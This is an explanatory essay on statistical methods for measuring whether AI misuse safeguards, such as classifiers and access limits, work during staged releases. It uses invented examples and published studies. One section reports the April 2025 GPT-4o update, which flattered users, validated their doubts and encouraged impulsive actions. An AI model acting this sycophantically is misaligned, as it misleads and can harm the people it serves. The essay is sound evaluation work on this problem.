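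The calculation assumes that the reminder affects harmful completions only by getting people to verify. If it also offered higher usage limits, or made users think the company was watching them, the estimate would be wrong. The calculation also assumes that the reminder didn't put anyone off verifying. Even then, the estimate of 10 applies only to people who verify if reminded but not otherwise. That group probably includes few people who plan to misuse the model, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of compulsory verification. The test also needs about 11 times as many sessions as one that could assign verification directly, because the reminder changes the status of only 30% of users.

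This design comes closest of the four to isolating the effect of user behaviour, provided people will change that behaviour when asked, for example by reading safety guidance. It can also isolate the effects of access that people have to apply for and policies they can opt into. It can't isolate the effect of testing, unless the developer is studying something like an invitation to customers to test their own products.

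### Spillover between users

All comparisons between groups of users assume that one user's setting doesn't affect another user's outcome. Misuse often violates this assumption. Suppose the misuse rate is 20 if nobody has a new classifier and 12 if everybody does. The developer gives the classifier to half of all accounts and keeps the rest as a holdback group. Some people whose requests are blocked keep opening new accounts until one lands in the holdback group. The rate falls to 8 in the group with the classifier and rises to 24 in the holdback group, so the measured effect is 16, twice the real effect of 8.

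Spillover can also hide an effect. If the classifier exposes a criminal operation with accounts in both groups, and the developer bans them all, the rate falls in the holdback group too. Assigning accounts that share an organisation or a payment card to the same group reduces both problems but leaves fewer independent units. A switchback avoids them because everyone has the same setting at the same time.

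A permanent holdback group can distort tests of features that connect two users. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) examined features that work only if neither user is held back. If 10% of users are in a permanent holdback group, a small test measures only about 90% of the feature's full effect, because some of each user's contacts can't use it. The paper corrects for this with the Wald estimator.

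### When users or the model change during a test

A randomised rollout and a laboratory test can rank two models differently even if both are accurate. Li imagined two models, each with 100 users who begin with a routine writing task. Both models succeed 90% of the time, but the new one more often writes something excellent, which encourages its users to try something difficult next. In the second round, the old model gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, and succeeds at 83.3% of them. The new model gets 10 routine requests and 80 difficult ones, and succeeds at 72.2%. Averaged over both rounds, the new model scores 81.1% and the old one 86.7%, although the new one is at least as good at routine tasks and better at difficult ones.

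The new model would do better than the old one in a laboratory test on fixed requests but worse in an A/B test. The same could happen with safety. A better model that attracts more ambitious misuse could have a higher rate of harmful completions even if it is less likely to comply with any given request. Li recommended reporting the mix of requests and the results for each type of task alongside the overall figure.

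The model can also change during a test. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) studied experiments in which people talk to a chatbot. Their running example randomly assigns people to a civil or a confrontational chatbot, then asks about their attitudes to democratic institutions. Researchers can use random assignment to estimate the effect of being assigned to one chatbot rather than the other. To interpret this as the effect of a particular set-up, they also have to assume that the set-up is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on other people's conversations. Fresh and Shin warned that this assumption is in doubt when a system is updated over time, remembers conversations or draws on shared sources of information.

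Model updates are routine in a staged release. Suppose a developer tests a classifier for four weeks and updates the underlying model after two. The classifier removes 8 harmful completions per 100,000 sessions from the old model and 2 from the new one. The comparison is still fair, because the groups with and without the classifier got the update on the same day. But the average effect is 5, which is not the effect on either model, and the developer needs the effect on the new model to decide whether to keep the classifier. If the developer recorded the model version for every session, it could calculate the two effects separately, each with half the data.

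Fresh and Shin also stressed that assigning a chatbot's instructions doesn't determine how the conversation goes. A therapist might calm a confrontational chatbot, whereas an internet troll would provoke it further. Even a well-run test of a more cautious model therefore wouldn't show whether its refusals, tone or answer length caused the effect.

### Using an earlier trial to judge an update

Running a new trial for every update would be slow and expensive. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows when an earlier trial can at least put limits on the effect of a model it didn't include. The method was developed for medical tools, such as software that alerts doctors to patients at risk of sepsis, but it can be applied to a classifier that blocks requests.

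For each case, the evaluator looks for a model in the trial that would have produced the same output as the new model. If the two models perform equally well overall, the evaluator uses the trial model's results for the new model. If the trial model performs worse overall, its results give a lower limit on how good the new model's outcome would be, and if it performs better, they give an upper limit. If no model in the trial produced that output for similar cases, the evaluator has to assume that the outcome could be anywhere from the worst possible to the best.

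The method assumes that the model's output and overall performance capture everything about the model that affects outcomes. It also assumes that, for a given output, better overall performance never makes an outcome worse. There must be a neutral output, such as no alert, after which people act as they would without the tool, and outcomes must have a known minimum and maximum.

Suppose a trial compared a classifier with no classifier, and the developer now wants to loosen it. Every request that the looser version would let through also got through in the group without a classifier, so the trial contains relevant data. A tighter version would block some requests that got through in both groups, and the trial has no data on the effect of blocking them. If there are 50 of these per 100,000 requests, the upper and lower limits on the rate of harmful completions are at least 50 per 100,000 apart,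 which is too wide to be useful when the rate is about 5 per 100,000. The developer could narrow the range by assuming that blocking a request never creates a harmful completion. Chen and Oberst acknowledged that their limits are pessimistic and that extra assumptions of this kind may be justified.

Their other assumptions are harder to defend for misuse than for medicine. Attackers change their requests to get past a classifier, and may try harder against a better one, whereas patients don't change their vital signs to get past an alert. Chen and Oberst recommended including at least two models with different performance in the trial, partly because this allows some checks. For example, if outcomes were worse under the better model in cases where both models give the same output, the performance assumption would be false.

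They also warned against choosing an update by its accuracy. In a simulated trial using values they chose, one new model's predictions were correct for 62.5% of patients and another's for 47.5%. Yet 71% of patients survived with the less accurate model and 48% with the more accurate one, which tended to raise alerts about patients whom an alert did little to help.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

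A randomised test can also fail because it measures the wrong outcome. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT app. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

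OpenAI had A/B tested the update on a small number of users, measuring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked the new version, and most of the company's offline tests also looked good. But none of the tests used to decide on the launch specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. By 27 April, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and the next day OpenAI began restoring the earlier version.

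Approval ratings were a particularly poor guide here, because people often like being agreed with. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the version OpenAI released had won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, argues that a company that releases only updates that pass a retention test is in effect training its product to retain users, whatever each update was for.

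The changes in this update may also have interacted. They included better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and one of them added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI normally tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

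OpenAI presented this as a probable explanation rather than a finding. To confirm it, the company would have to run a factorial test that measured sycophancy. If OpenAI had measured sycophancy in its A/B test of the complete update, it could have detected the total effect.

### Withholding a safeguard

A holdback group raises an ethical problem, because the developer deliberately leaves some accounts without a measure that it believes will prevent harm. In the earlier example, where the safeguard halves the rate of harmful completions from 5 to 2.5, 940,000 sessions without the safeguard would contain about 24 more harmful completions than the same number of sessions with it. A 2% holdback group would have about 16 extra. Medical trials usually ask participants to accept such risks for themselves, but the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model and can't consent.

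One reply is that staging already makes the public wait for a model that vetted partners have, and leaves the first users without the safeguards that the developer builds later. If some people have to wait anyway, choosing them at random doesn't add to the total delay, and it is arguably fairer than serving the most valuable customers first.

Giving every account the safeguard eventually doesn't justify a delay that exists only for the experiment. *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* found that 13 of 31 articles on such trials defended the design on the grounds that everyone would eventually get the treatment. It questioned why delaying an effective treatment should be permissible if denying it is not, and noted that some people leave before their turn comes. Hargreaves and colleagues considered a stepped wedge easiest to justify when a gradual rollout is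 going ahead for practical reasons. A developer that can switch on a finished classifier for every account within minutes has no practical reason for a gradual rollout.

A developer may still have a good reason to run the trial if it doesn't know whether the safeguard does more good than harm. For example, Anthropic expected the classifier it added to Fable 5 in July to block some harmless coding requests. A developer could also stop the trial if harmful completions reach a set limit, or hold back only the latest version of a classifier and leave the previous one in place.

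How much risk is acceptable depends on the worst thing that could happen in the holdback group. A few extra phishing emails might be acceptable if they let a developer learn whether a safeguard works, but one extra set of usable instructions for a biological weapon would not be. For safeguards against harm that severe, a developer should rely on laboratory tests and use randomised rollouts only for questions that don't require leaving anyone unprotected, such as which of two equally strict classifiers interrupts fewer harmless requests.

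## Comparing groups that gain access at different times

Developers often introduce a change for one group of users before another without choosing the groups at random. A contract, a regulator or a software delay may determine who goes first. An evaluator can still learn about the change's effect by comparing how the outcome shifts in the group that has the new setting and in the group still waiting for it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2025) calls its simplest form "canonical". This form has two groups and two periods, and only one group gets the change.

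### Two groups and two periods

Suppose a developer switches on a new classifier for business customers on 1 March and for subscribers on 1 April. Here are invented rates of harmful completions per 100,000 sessions:

| | February | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Business customers (classifier from March)** | 20 | 11 | −9 |
| **Subscribers (no classifier yet)** | 32 | 28 | −4 |

The estimate is the change in the group with the classifier minus the change in the group without it:

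effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before) = (11 − 20) − (28 − 32) = −5

A before-and-after comparison of business customers would give an estimated reduction of 9 from the classifier, but this includes a fall of 4 that subscribers also had. Comparing the two groups in March would give an estimate of 17, which is too high because business customers had a lower rate to begin with. Difference-in-differences removes both the shared fall and the initial gap from the estimate.

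This comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the classifier, business customers' rate would also have fallen by 4, from 20 to 16. An evaluator can check whether the two groups' rates moved in parallel in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but not proven. *Using Difference-in-Differences to Identify Causal Effects of COVID-19 Policies* (Goodman-Bacon and Marcus, 2020) recommends estimating the difference between the groups separately for each day before and after a policy starts. If a gap opens before the start date, something other than the policy is probably affecting the outcome.

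The assumption also depends on whether changes are measured in absolute or percentage terms. Subscribers' rate fell by 4, or 12.5%. If business customers' rate would have fallen by the same percentage without the classifier, it would have reached 17.5, which means the classifier removed 6.5 instead of 5. Trends that are parallel in absolute terms generally aren't parallel in percentage terms, so the evaluator has to choose one and defend the choice, preferably before seeing the results.

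### Why access tiers strain the assumption

Vetted partners are a poor comparison for the public because the developer chose them for being different. Subtracting the partners' change from the public's removes any constant difference between the groups, but the groups may also react differently to events. Suppose partners have a steady rate of 1 and the public has a rate of 10. A jailbreak then spreads on social media and would raise the public's rate to 16, but a new classifier applied only to the public holds it at 11. The estimate is (11 − 10) − (1 − 1) = +1, so the classifier appears to have raised the rate by 1 when it actually lowered it by 5.

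Callaway and Sant'Anna's *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018) covers cases where trends are parallel only among groups with the same observed characteristics. Comparing partner banks with other banks, rather than with everyone, may therefore help. But vetting may also depend on things that no dataset records, such as how much the developer trusts a bank's security staff.

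Goodman-Bacon and Marcus described several other ways the assumption can fail. Their example compared Madrid, which locked down on 14 March 2020, with Liverpool, which locked down on 24 March. Madrid's outbreak was growing faster in early March, and its infections might have peaked and fallen sooner even without a lockdown. A developer that tightens safeguards first in the tier where misuse is surging creates the same problem.

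Advance notice can also distort the estimate. In both cities, trips to grocery shops and pharmacies rose just before lockdown. If business customers in the earlier example had rushed to send risky requests in February, after hearing about the classifier, their rate that month might have been 26 instead of 20. The estimate would then have been (11 − 26) − (28 − 32) = −11, more than twice the real effect. Using a month before the announcement as the baseline would avoid this. Before the launch of a new model, people may save their most ambitious requests for it, which would make the launch appear to cause a larger rise in misuse than it really did.

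Spillover between groups is also a problem. About 3,000 football fans travelled from Spain to Liverpool for a match on 11 March, so infections in Liverpool depended partly on Spain's policies. Such links usually make a lockdown look less effective than it is, because it also protects the comparison city. In a study of AI misuse, spillover can bias the estimate in either direction, as it can in a randomised rollout.

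Even when none of this happens, the estimate applies only to the groups that got the change. A classifier's effect on vetted partners may be weak evidence of its effect on the public.

### When groups start on several dates

A staged release usually has more than two tiers and more than two dates. The usual approach is a two-way fixed effects regression, one of the models in Griffin and colleagues' simulations:

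rate in tier g in month t = constant for tier g + constant for month t + b × D(g, t) + error

D(g, t) is 1 if the tier has the classifier that month and 0 if it doesn't, and b is supposed to be the classifier's effect. *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2019) explains that the regression calculates b as a weighted average of every comparison of two groups and two periods in which one group's status changes and the other's doesn't. Every group serves as the comparison group in some of these, including groups that already have the classifier.

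Those last comparisons cause trouble if the effect grows over time, as it might if users take a few weeks to find out that their requests no longer work. Suppose a classifier removes 4 harmful completions per 100,000 sessions in its first month and 12 in its second, and nothing else changes. Bold figures are for tiers with the classifier:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tier A** | 40 | **36** | **28** |
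| **Tier B** | 30 | 30 | **26** |

From January to February, harm falls by 4 in tier A and doesn't change in tier B, which gives the correct first-month effect of −4. From February to March, tier B gets the classifier and its harm falls by 4, but harm in tier A falls by 8 because its classifier is becoming more effective. Using tier A as the comparison group gives an estimate for tier B of −4 + 8 = +4. The regression weights the two comparisons equally, so its estimated effect is zero, although the classifier reduced harm in every tier and month in which it was running.

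Goodman-Bacon showed that the regression is generally biased when effects change over time. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) points out that the regression works well when there are only two periods.

Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid the faulty comparisons by using only units that haven't yet had the change as the comparison group. They group units by the date each first got the change and estimate a separate effect for each group in each period. The evaluator can then average these effects, for example weighting them by group size. In the table, only tier A's February effect of −4 can come from a valid comparison, because both tiers have the classifier by March. If we add a tier C that doesn't have the classifier and stays at 25 throughout, tier A's effect in March is (28 − 40) − (25 − 25) = −12, and tier B's is −4. The simple average of the three effects is −6.7.

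This method discards some data to keep the comparison fair. Once the last tier has the classifier, no group without it is left for comparison, so a release that reaches the public after two months can't show the classifier's effect after six months. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) makes a similar point about changes in degree, such as a classifier's strictness. If past settings still affect the outcome, only units whose setting has stayed the same since the start are valid comparisons.

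### When each tier gets a different mix of changes

Suppose four tiers of equal size all have a rate of 40. The developer then adds a classifier to one tier, an access limit to another, both to a third and neither to the fourth. The classifier lowers the rate by 10 in each tier that has it. The access limit lowers the rate by 4 in the tier that gets it alone, but by 16 in the tier that gets both, where many accounts are anonymous.

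| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| **Classifier only** | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| **Access limit only** | 40 | 36 | −4 |
| **Both** | 40 | 14 | −26 |

A regression that includes both measures can estimate each one separately because some tiers have only one of them. Its estimate for the classifier is the average of two comparisons. The difference between the tier with only the classifier and the tier with neither measure is −10. The difference between the tier with both and the tier with only the access limit is −26 + 4 = −22. The average is −16, so the estimate for the classifier includes a reduction of 6 that the access limit achieved.

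De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments*, proved that with two treatments, the estimate for one is a weighted sum of its own effects plus a weighted sum of the other's. They call the second sum contamination. Its weights add up to zero, so it disappears if the other treatment works equally well in every group and at all times, but safeguards seldom work that uniformly.

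If there are only two periods and no tier is treated in the first, adding an interaction term fixes the problem. In the example, the regression would then give the correct −10 for the classifier. It would also give an interaction of −12, which would look as if the two safeguards reinforced each other, although the access limit works better in one tier. With more periods, the interaction term can make the problem worse, as it did in the team's data on American daycare regulations.

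The comparison can be contaminated even if no tier has both measures. Suppose tier A gets a classifier in March that removes 5, while tier B has had identity checks since February, which remove 4 that month and 10 in March. From February to March, tier A changes by −5 and tier B by −6. The difference is −5 − (−6) = +1, so the classifier again appears harmful.

Including every other change in the regression can increase the possible bias in an estimate. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille reanalysed a study of how two regulations affected the quality of daycare: the schooling required of directors and the minimum number of staff per child. Assuming only that no effect exceeded some fixed size, they calculated the largest possible bias in the estimate for directors' schooling. It was almost five times as large when the regression included the other regulations as when it left them out. In simulations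 by Griffin and colleagues, including both policies gave better results, but each policy had the same effect in every state. An evaluator therefore needs some idea of how much effects vary before choosing which changes to include.

Their own estimator compares groups that switch only one treatment with groups that started from the same combination of treatments and switch none. For the classifier, that means comparing a tier that adds only the classifier with a tier that had the same settings beforehand and changes nothing. This removes the contamination but discards most of the data. In the daycare study, only a few of the groups that switched had valid comparisons. A developer that always changes several things at once would have none.

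### Packages and triple differences

Governments also changed several things at once in the pandemic. Around the time of its lockdown, Spain encouraged social distancing (9 March), closed Madrid's schools (13 March) and banned public events (14 March). Goodman-Bacon and Marcus wrote that to isolate the lockdown's effect, researchers would need a comparison city affected by the same other measures. Liverpool was unsuitable because its schools were still open. Similarly, a developer would need to compare a tier that gets a classifier and a new usage policy with a tier that gets only the policy on the same day.

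If no such tier exists, the evaluator may still be able to work out the direction of the bias. Britain's distancing advice of 16 March would have reduced infections in Liverpool and made Madrid's lockdown look less effective. If the estimate still showed a benefit, that bias could not explain it. But Madrid's school closures would make the lockdown look more effective, so they are a reason to doubt a favourable estimate.

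A triple difference adds a further comparison, using a kind of request or user that only one of the changes touches. Suppose tier A gets an access limit and, on the same day, a classifier that reads only requests about hacking. Tier B gets neither:

| | Hacking, before | Hacking, after | Biology, before | Biology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tier A** | 30 | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| **Tier B** | 25 | 22 | 15 | 14 |

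For hacking, difference-in-differences gives (12 − 30) − (22 − 25) = −15, which is the effect of the whole package. For biology, it gives (14 − 20) − (14 − 15) = −5, which is the effect of the access limit alone. Subtracting the biology estimate from the hacking estimate leaves −10 as the effect of the classifier. The earlier comparison of hacking with biology used only one group of users, so a new hacking jailbreak would have distorted it. In this comparison, tier B is also exposed to the jailbreak, so the jailbreak's effect cancels out if it raises hacking misuse equally in both tiers.

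The estimate of −10 depends on the access limit having removed as many harmful completions in hacking as in biology. If it removed the same percentage instead, the classifier's effect was smaller. Without either measure, tier A's biology rate would have been 19, so the access limit cut it by about 26%. The same percentage cut would have taken hacking from 27 to about 20, and the classifier would have removed only 8. The estimate also depends on the classifier not affecting the biology rate. If people blocked from hacking close their accounts and stop asking about biology too, the classifier lowers both rates, and the triple difference understates its effect.

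Evaluators who put both kinds of request into one regression need separate month constants for each kind, to keep the estimated effect on one from including part of the effect on the other. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille found that this happens when researchers estimate effects for two types of group together, such as rich and poor counties, with shared constants for each period.

### Synthetic control

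Sometimes no single group follows a parallel path, but a mixture of groups does. In the synthetic control method, the evaluator weights several unaffected groups so that their average matches the affected group before the change, and uses that average afterwards as the counterfactual. In this invented example, tier A gets a classifier in April:

| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
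| **Tier A** | 35 | 29 | 32 | **17** |
| **Tier B** | 40 | 32 | 36 | 24 |
| **Tier C** | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **75% B and 25% C** | 35 | 29 | 32 | 23 |

The mixture matches tier A exactly for three months and falls to 23 in April, so the classifier removed an estimated 6. Comparing tier A with tier C alone would have given an estimate of 15, because whatever lowered the rate in tier B didn't affect tier C.

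The method assumes that a mixture that matched tier A before April would have kept matching it. Three months are too few to be confident of that, since a good match over a short period may be luck. An ordinary weighted average also can't fall outside the range of the groups in it, so if vetted partners have a rate of 1 and every other tier is above 5, no mixture of the other tiers will match them. If tier A had also received an access limit in April, the 6 would be the combined effect of both changes.

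### Predicting combinations that nobody has tried

*Synthetic Combinations* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Vijaykumar, 2023) extends the idea to several changes at once. The method predicts each unit's outcome under every combination, including combinations that no unit has had. With 10 safeguards there are 1,024 combinations, so 200 organisations would have 204,800 potential outcomes, far too many to test.

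The method has two steps. The first takes "donor" units, which the evaluator has observed under many combinations of safeguards, and estimates each donor's rate under the combinations not observed. Suppose a donor has a rate of 40 with no safeguards, 28 with a classifier alone, 32 with an access limit alone and 36 with monitoring alone. If the safeguards don't interact, all three together would reduce the rate by 12 + 8 + 4 = 24, to 16. For a second donor with rates of 20, 16, 14 and 18, in the same order, the same calculation gives a rate of 8 with all three.

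The method then expresses every other unit as a mixture of donors. Suppose another organisation has a rate of 30 with no safeguards and 22 with the classifier. Both figures are halfway between those of the two donors, so the method predicts a rate of 12 with all three safeguards, halfway between the donors' rates of 16 and 8.

The example assumes no interactions to keep the arithmetic short. The actual method allows for interactions as long as only a few matter, and uses the lasso, a form of regression that sets most terms to zero, to identify them from the data. Researchers often make a similar assumption in factorial experiments by ignoring interactions among three or more treatments. However, every interaction was large in the earlier invented laboratory test of three safeguards.

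Agarwal and colleagues also assume that units are similar enough for a few patterns to describe them all. The choice of which combinations to observe can depend on a unit's lasting characteristics, but not on temporary changes. A developer can therefore give riskier customers stricter settings without invalidating the method, but if it tightens the settings whenever a customer's misuse spikes, the predictions will be wrong.

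A staged release rarely provides suitable donors. If every organisation goes from no safeguards to all three on the same day, the evaluator observes each one under only two combinations, but the calculation needs four even if the safeguards don't interact. The method also assumes that an organisation's outcome under a given combination doesn't depend on when it is observed. If an organisation tries four combinations in four successive months, a general decline in misuse would make the later combinations look better.

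In the paper's test on real data, which used people's ratings of sets of films, the method outperformed two standard alternatives. Film tastes are probably more stable than attackers' tactics. The method may be more useful for planning a release than for explaining a past one, because the paper shows how to choose donors and randomly assign combinations to them so that the method's assumptions are likely to hold.

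### An AI writing tool on a petition platform

The rollout of an AI tool on the petition website Change.org let researchers use several of these methods. The tool, added in 2023 and built on an OpenAI model, drafts a petition from a short description. The United States, Great Britain and Canada got full access at the start of October, but Australia did not until late December because of what staff described as internal logistics. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses the 11 weeks up to 15 December to estimate the tool's effects, with Australia as the comparison country.

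They compared 42,111 English-language petitions from those weeks with 237,020 from the 65 weeks before anyone had the tool. Over the earlier period, the trends in Australia didn't differ significantly from those in the other three countries. These are the estimated effects of access, with 95% confidence intervals that treat each country as a single unit:

| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
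| **Median length** | +53.6 words | 39.0 to 68.2 |
| **Reading level (US school grades)** | +1.49 | 1.28 to 1.69 |
| **Variety of vocabulary (0 to 1)** | +0.049 | 0.042 to 0.055 |
| **Share with a comment within 30 days** | −2.5 points | −8.3 to 3.3 |
| **Share with at least 10 signatures** | −5.3 points | −11.6 to 1.0 |

Petitions became about 49% longer and used harder, more varied language. The average similarity between petitions also rose by 23%. But they didn't attract more support, and may have attracted less.

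Four countries are too few for reliable intervals of this kind, so the team's main analysis grouped the data by month instead. With that grouping, the fall in the share reaching 10 signatures was statistically significant, but the fall in comments still wasn't. Neither grouping removes the risk of relying on one comparison country. If a national event made Australians more willing to sign petitions that autumn, the tool would appear to have reduced signatures elsewhere. The evidence on style is much stronger because Australian petitions later changed in the same way. The word "implement" became far more common in petition titles in the other three countries in October, and in Australian titles around December, when Australians got the tool.

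The team also estimated effects week by week. Petitions were 50 to 70 words longer in the weeks after the launch. In most weeks, the share with a comment was about 5 percentage points lower, which is twice the overall estimate. The weekly figures use a single week as the baseline, so anything unusual about that week affects all of them.

For a synthetic control, Corpus and colleagues added New Zealand and India, which also got the tool late. Neither had followed a parallel trend on its own, but weighted mixtures of the three countries with late access could stand in for each of the United States, Britain and Canada. The estimates were similar in direction and size to those from difference-in-differences. When the team adjusted for characteristics such as the share of new users, the changes in style remained, but there was no clear change in support. The team also ran a placebo test with the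 launch date set a year earlier and found no significant effects.

An influx of less skilled writers could have hidden a benefit. The team couldn't use difference-in-differences to check for this because the number of people writing petitions had followed different trends in different countries. Instead, they compared that number with a forecast based on earlier data and found no clear change. They also looked at 4,611 people who had written more than one petition in the three countries with early access. Among those who got the tool between their first and second petitions, the second was 39% longer, compared with 6% for people who never had it and 7% for people who had it both times.

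The results on support among these writers are weaker than they look. Among people who got the tool between their first and second petitions, the odds of getting a comment fell by 25% from the first to the second, which was statistically significant. Among people who never had the tool, the odds fell by 18%, which wasn't significant. But the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance. The largest fall, 34%, was among people who had the tool for both petitions.

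Change.org ran an A/B test in the three countries from April to September 2023, which made the start date unclear because the researchers didn't know who had the tool or what share of users did. Suppose the tool adds 50 words to the average petition and 40% of writers had it during those 26 weeks. Counting the test period as "before" would reduce the estimated effect to about 44 words, and counting it as "after" would reduce it to about 29. The instructions behind the tool also kept changing during the test, which caused spikes in the style of petitions.

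Corpus and colleagues therefore left those weeks out. This avoided mixing people with and without the tool, but it left a six-month gap between the two periods they compared. Their estimates depend on trends in the four countries staying parallel throughout that gap, when people everywhere were also starting to use general chatbots. By mid-December, the team's detection software classified 27.7% of Australian petitions as AI-generated, compared with 67.9% in the countries with the tool. If Change.org had shared a record of which users had the tool on which days, the A/B test could have provided better evidence than the launch.

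## Breaks in time, eligibility cut-offs and reversals

If a developer changes a setting for every user on the same day, there is no unchanged group to compare against, so difference-in-differences won't work. The evaluator can still use outcome data from before the change to estimate where the outcome was heading.

### Interrupted time series

In an interrupted time series, the evaluator measures the outcome at regular intervals and fits one line to the figures before the change and another to those after it. The continuation of the first line serves as the counterfactual. The equation is:

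rate in week t = b0 + b1 × t + b2 × D(t) + b3 × D(t) × (t − k) + error

Here k is the first week with the change, and D(t) is 0 before week k and 1 from then on. The starting level is b0, and the weekly trend before the change is b1. The change in level, b2, is the jump or drop in week k. The change in trend, b3, is the weekly trend after the change minus b1.

Suppose the rate of harmful completions starts at 40 per 100,000 sessions and falls by 0.5 a week. In week 21, the developer switches on a classifier, which lowers the rate by 6 at once and by a further 0.3 each week on top of the old trend. By week 31, the old trend would have brought the rate to 24.5, but the actual rate is 15.5, so the classifier's effect that week is 9. Comparing the average of the first 20 weeks with the average of the next 20 would show a fall of about 19, of which 10 comes from the old trend.

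The old trend may not be a straight line. Suppose curious users push the rate to 40 in the week after a launch, and it then falls to 30, 25 and 22.5 as it settles towards 20. A straight line fitted to those four weeks predicts about 15 for week 5, but the rate would have been about 21 without any change. A classifier that has no effect, introduced in week 5, would therefore appear to raise the rate by about 6. Neighbouring weeks also tend to resemble each other, and a regression that treats them as independent will give too narrow a margin of error.

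The main threat is any other event in the same week. The first line already includes slow influences such as fading publicity, but a new jailbreak or a price cut can cause a sudden break that looks just like the effect of a safeguard. In a staged release, other changes often start on the same day by design, and b2 and b3 then measure the effect of the whole package. The classifier added to Fable 5 in July is even harder to evaluate because the model was suspended in the weeks just before.

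### Checks on a break

Suppose harmful completions about hacking fall by 6 in the week a developer adds a hacking classifier to its chat app. The evaluator can make three checks, each of which deals with different alternative explanations:

| Check | What it can rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparison series:** hacking requests in a coding tool without the classifier | Events that affect both products, such as a widely shared jailbreak | Events that affect only the chat app |
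| **Placebo date:** the same analysis with a made-up start date | Ordinary fluctuations or seasonal patterns that the method mistakes for an effect | Anything unusual about the real date |
| **Negative-control outcome:** biology requests in the chat app, which the classifier doesn't read | Changes that affect all misuse in the app, such as an access limit | Changes that affect only hacking, such as a repair to the model's refusals |

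The evaluator can compare the real break with 30 placebo dates to see how unusual it is. If nine of them show a fall of at least 6, the real fall could easily be due to chance. A placebo date exactly a year earlier helps check for seasonal patterns.

A result close to zero is reassuring only if the check could have detected a problem. If the margin of error at a placebo date is ±10, the check can't rule out a false effect of 6. The comparison series and the control outcome also have to be unaffected by the classifier. People who leave the chat app because of the classifier may take their hacking requests to the coding tool, which would make the classifier look more effective than it is.

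### Drift in a chatbot over four weeks

A chatbot's behaviour can drift over several weeks without any announced change, and an evaluator who ignores this may attribute the drift to a new safeguard. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, looked for such drift in conversations between 110 people and a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The participants talked to the chatbot once a week for four weeks, and it retained information from earlier sessions.

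The team used a language model to sort users' messages into five categories, including distress with an external cause, distress with an internal cause and requests for help, and to sort the chatbot's replies into seven. They then estimated how likely each kind of reply was to each kind of message, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a system's behaviour which responses it favours. The probability of a follow-up question fell by about 6.5 percentage points a week when the distress had an external cause and by 8.3 points a week when the cause was internal. For distress with an internal cause, the chatbot also became more likely to set boundaries or refer users to outside help.

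Changes in the mix of problems users brought explained none of the decline in the share of replies that were follow-up questions. Chu and colleagues found no detectable change in the mix of message categories from week to week. They also recalculated the results with the mix held at its week 1 values, a form of standardisation, and the share still fell by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 6.2 in the original data.

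These checks are good evidence against one explanation, but they can't detect changes within a category. Someone who mentions a bad day in week 1 and describes a family crisis in week 4 could be in the same category both times. The finding for distress from within is also the less certain of the two, because the decline in that category was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the team counted replies directly and allowed for differences between users.

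The study also can't show why the chatbot changed. The chatbot's memory of each user grew over the four weeks, and the service behind it may have changed too. Starting a new group of users every week would help separate these explanations. If newcomers in week 4 got as few follow-up questions that week as the original users, the service had probably changed. If they got as many as the original users did in week 1, the growing memory would be the more likely cause.

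### Eligibility cut-offs

Some rules depend on a threshold instead of a date. A developer might apply a safeguard to users under 18, customers who spend less than a certain amount, or accounts with a high risk score. Regression discontinuity compares people just above the threshold with people just below it, who should be similar in most other ways.

Suppose a developer monitors every account with a risk score of 70 or more. Here are invented rates of harmful completions per 100,000 sessions:

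| Risk score | 50 to 60 | 60 to 70 | 70 to 80 | 80 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rate** | 20 | 26 | **24** | **30** |

Riskier accounts have higher rates anyway, so comparing the average rate of monitored accounts (27) with that of the others (23) makes monitoring look harmful when it isn't. Within each pair of bands, the rate rises by 6 for every 10 points of risk. At a score of 70, the line extended from the left gives a rate of 29 and the line extended from the right gives 21, so monitoring lowered the rate by an estimated 8 at the cut-off. The equation is the same as for an interrupted time series, with the score in place of the week and the cut-off in place of k.

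The estimate applies to accounts with scores near 70 and may be wrong for accounts at 95. It also assumes that people can't choose their side of the cut-off, but customers can spend a few dollars more to reach a tier with looser rules, and children can enter a false date of birth. An unusually large number of accounts just on the favourable side suggests that people are doing this. Using a narrower range of scores makes the two sides more alike but leaves fewer accounts, which is a serious drawback when harmful completions are rare.

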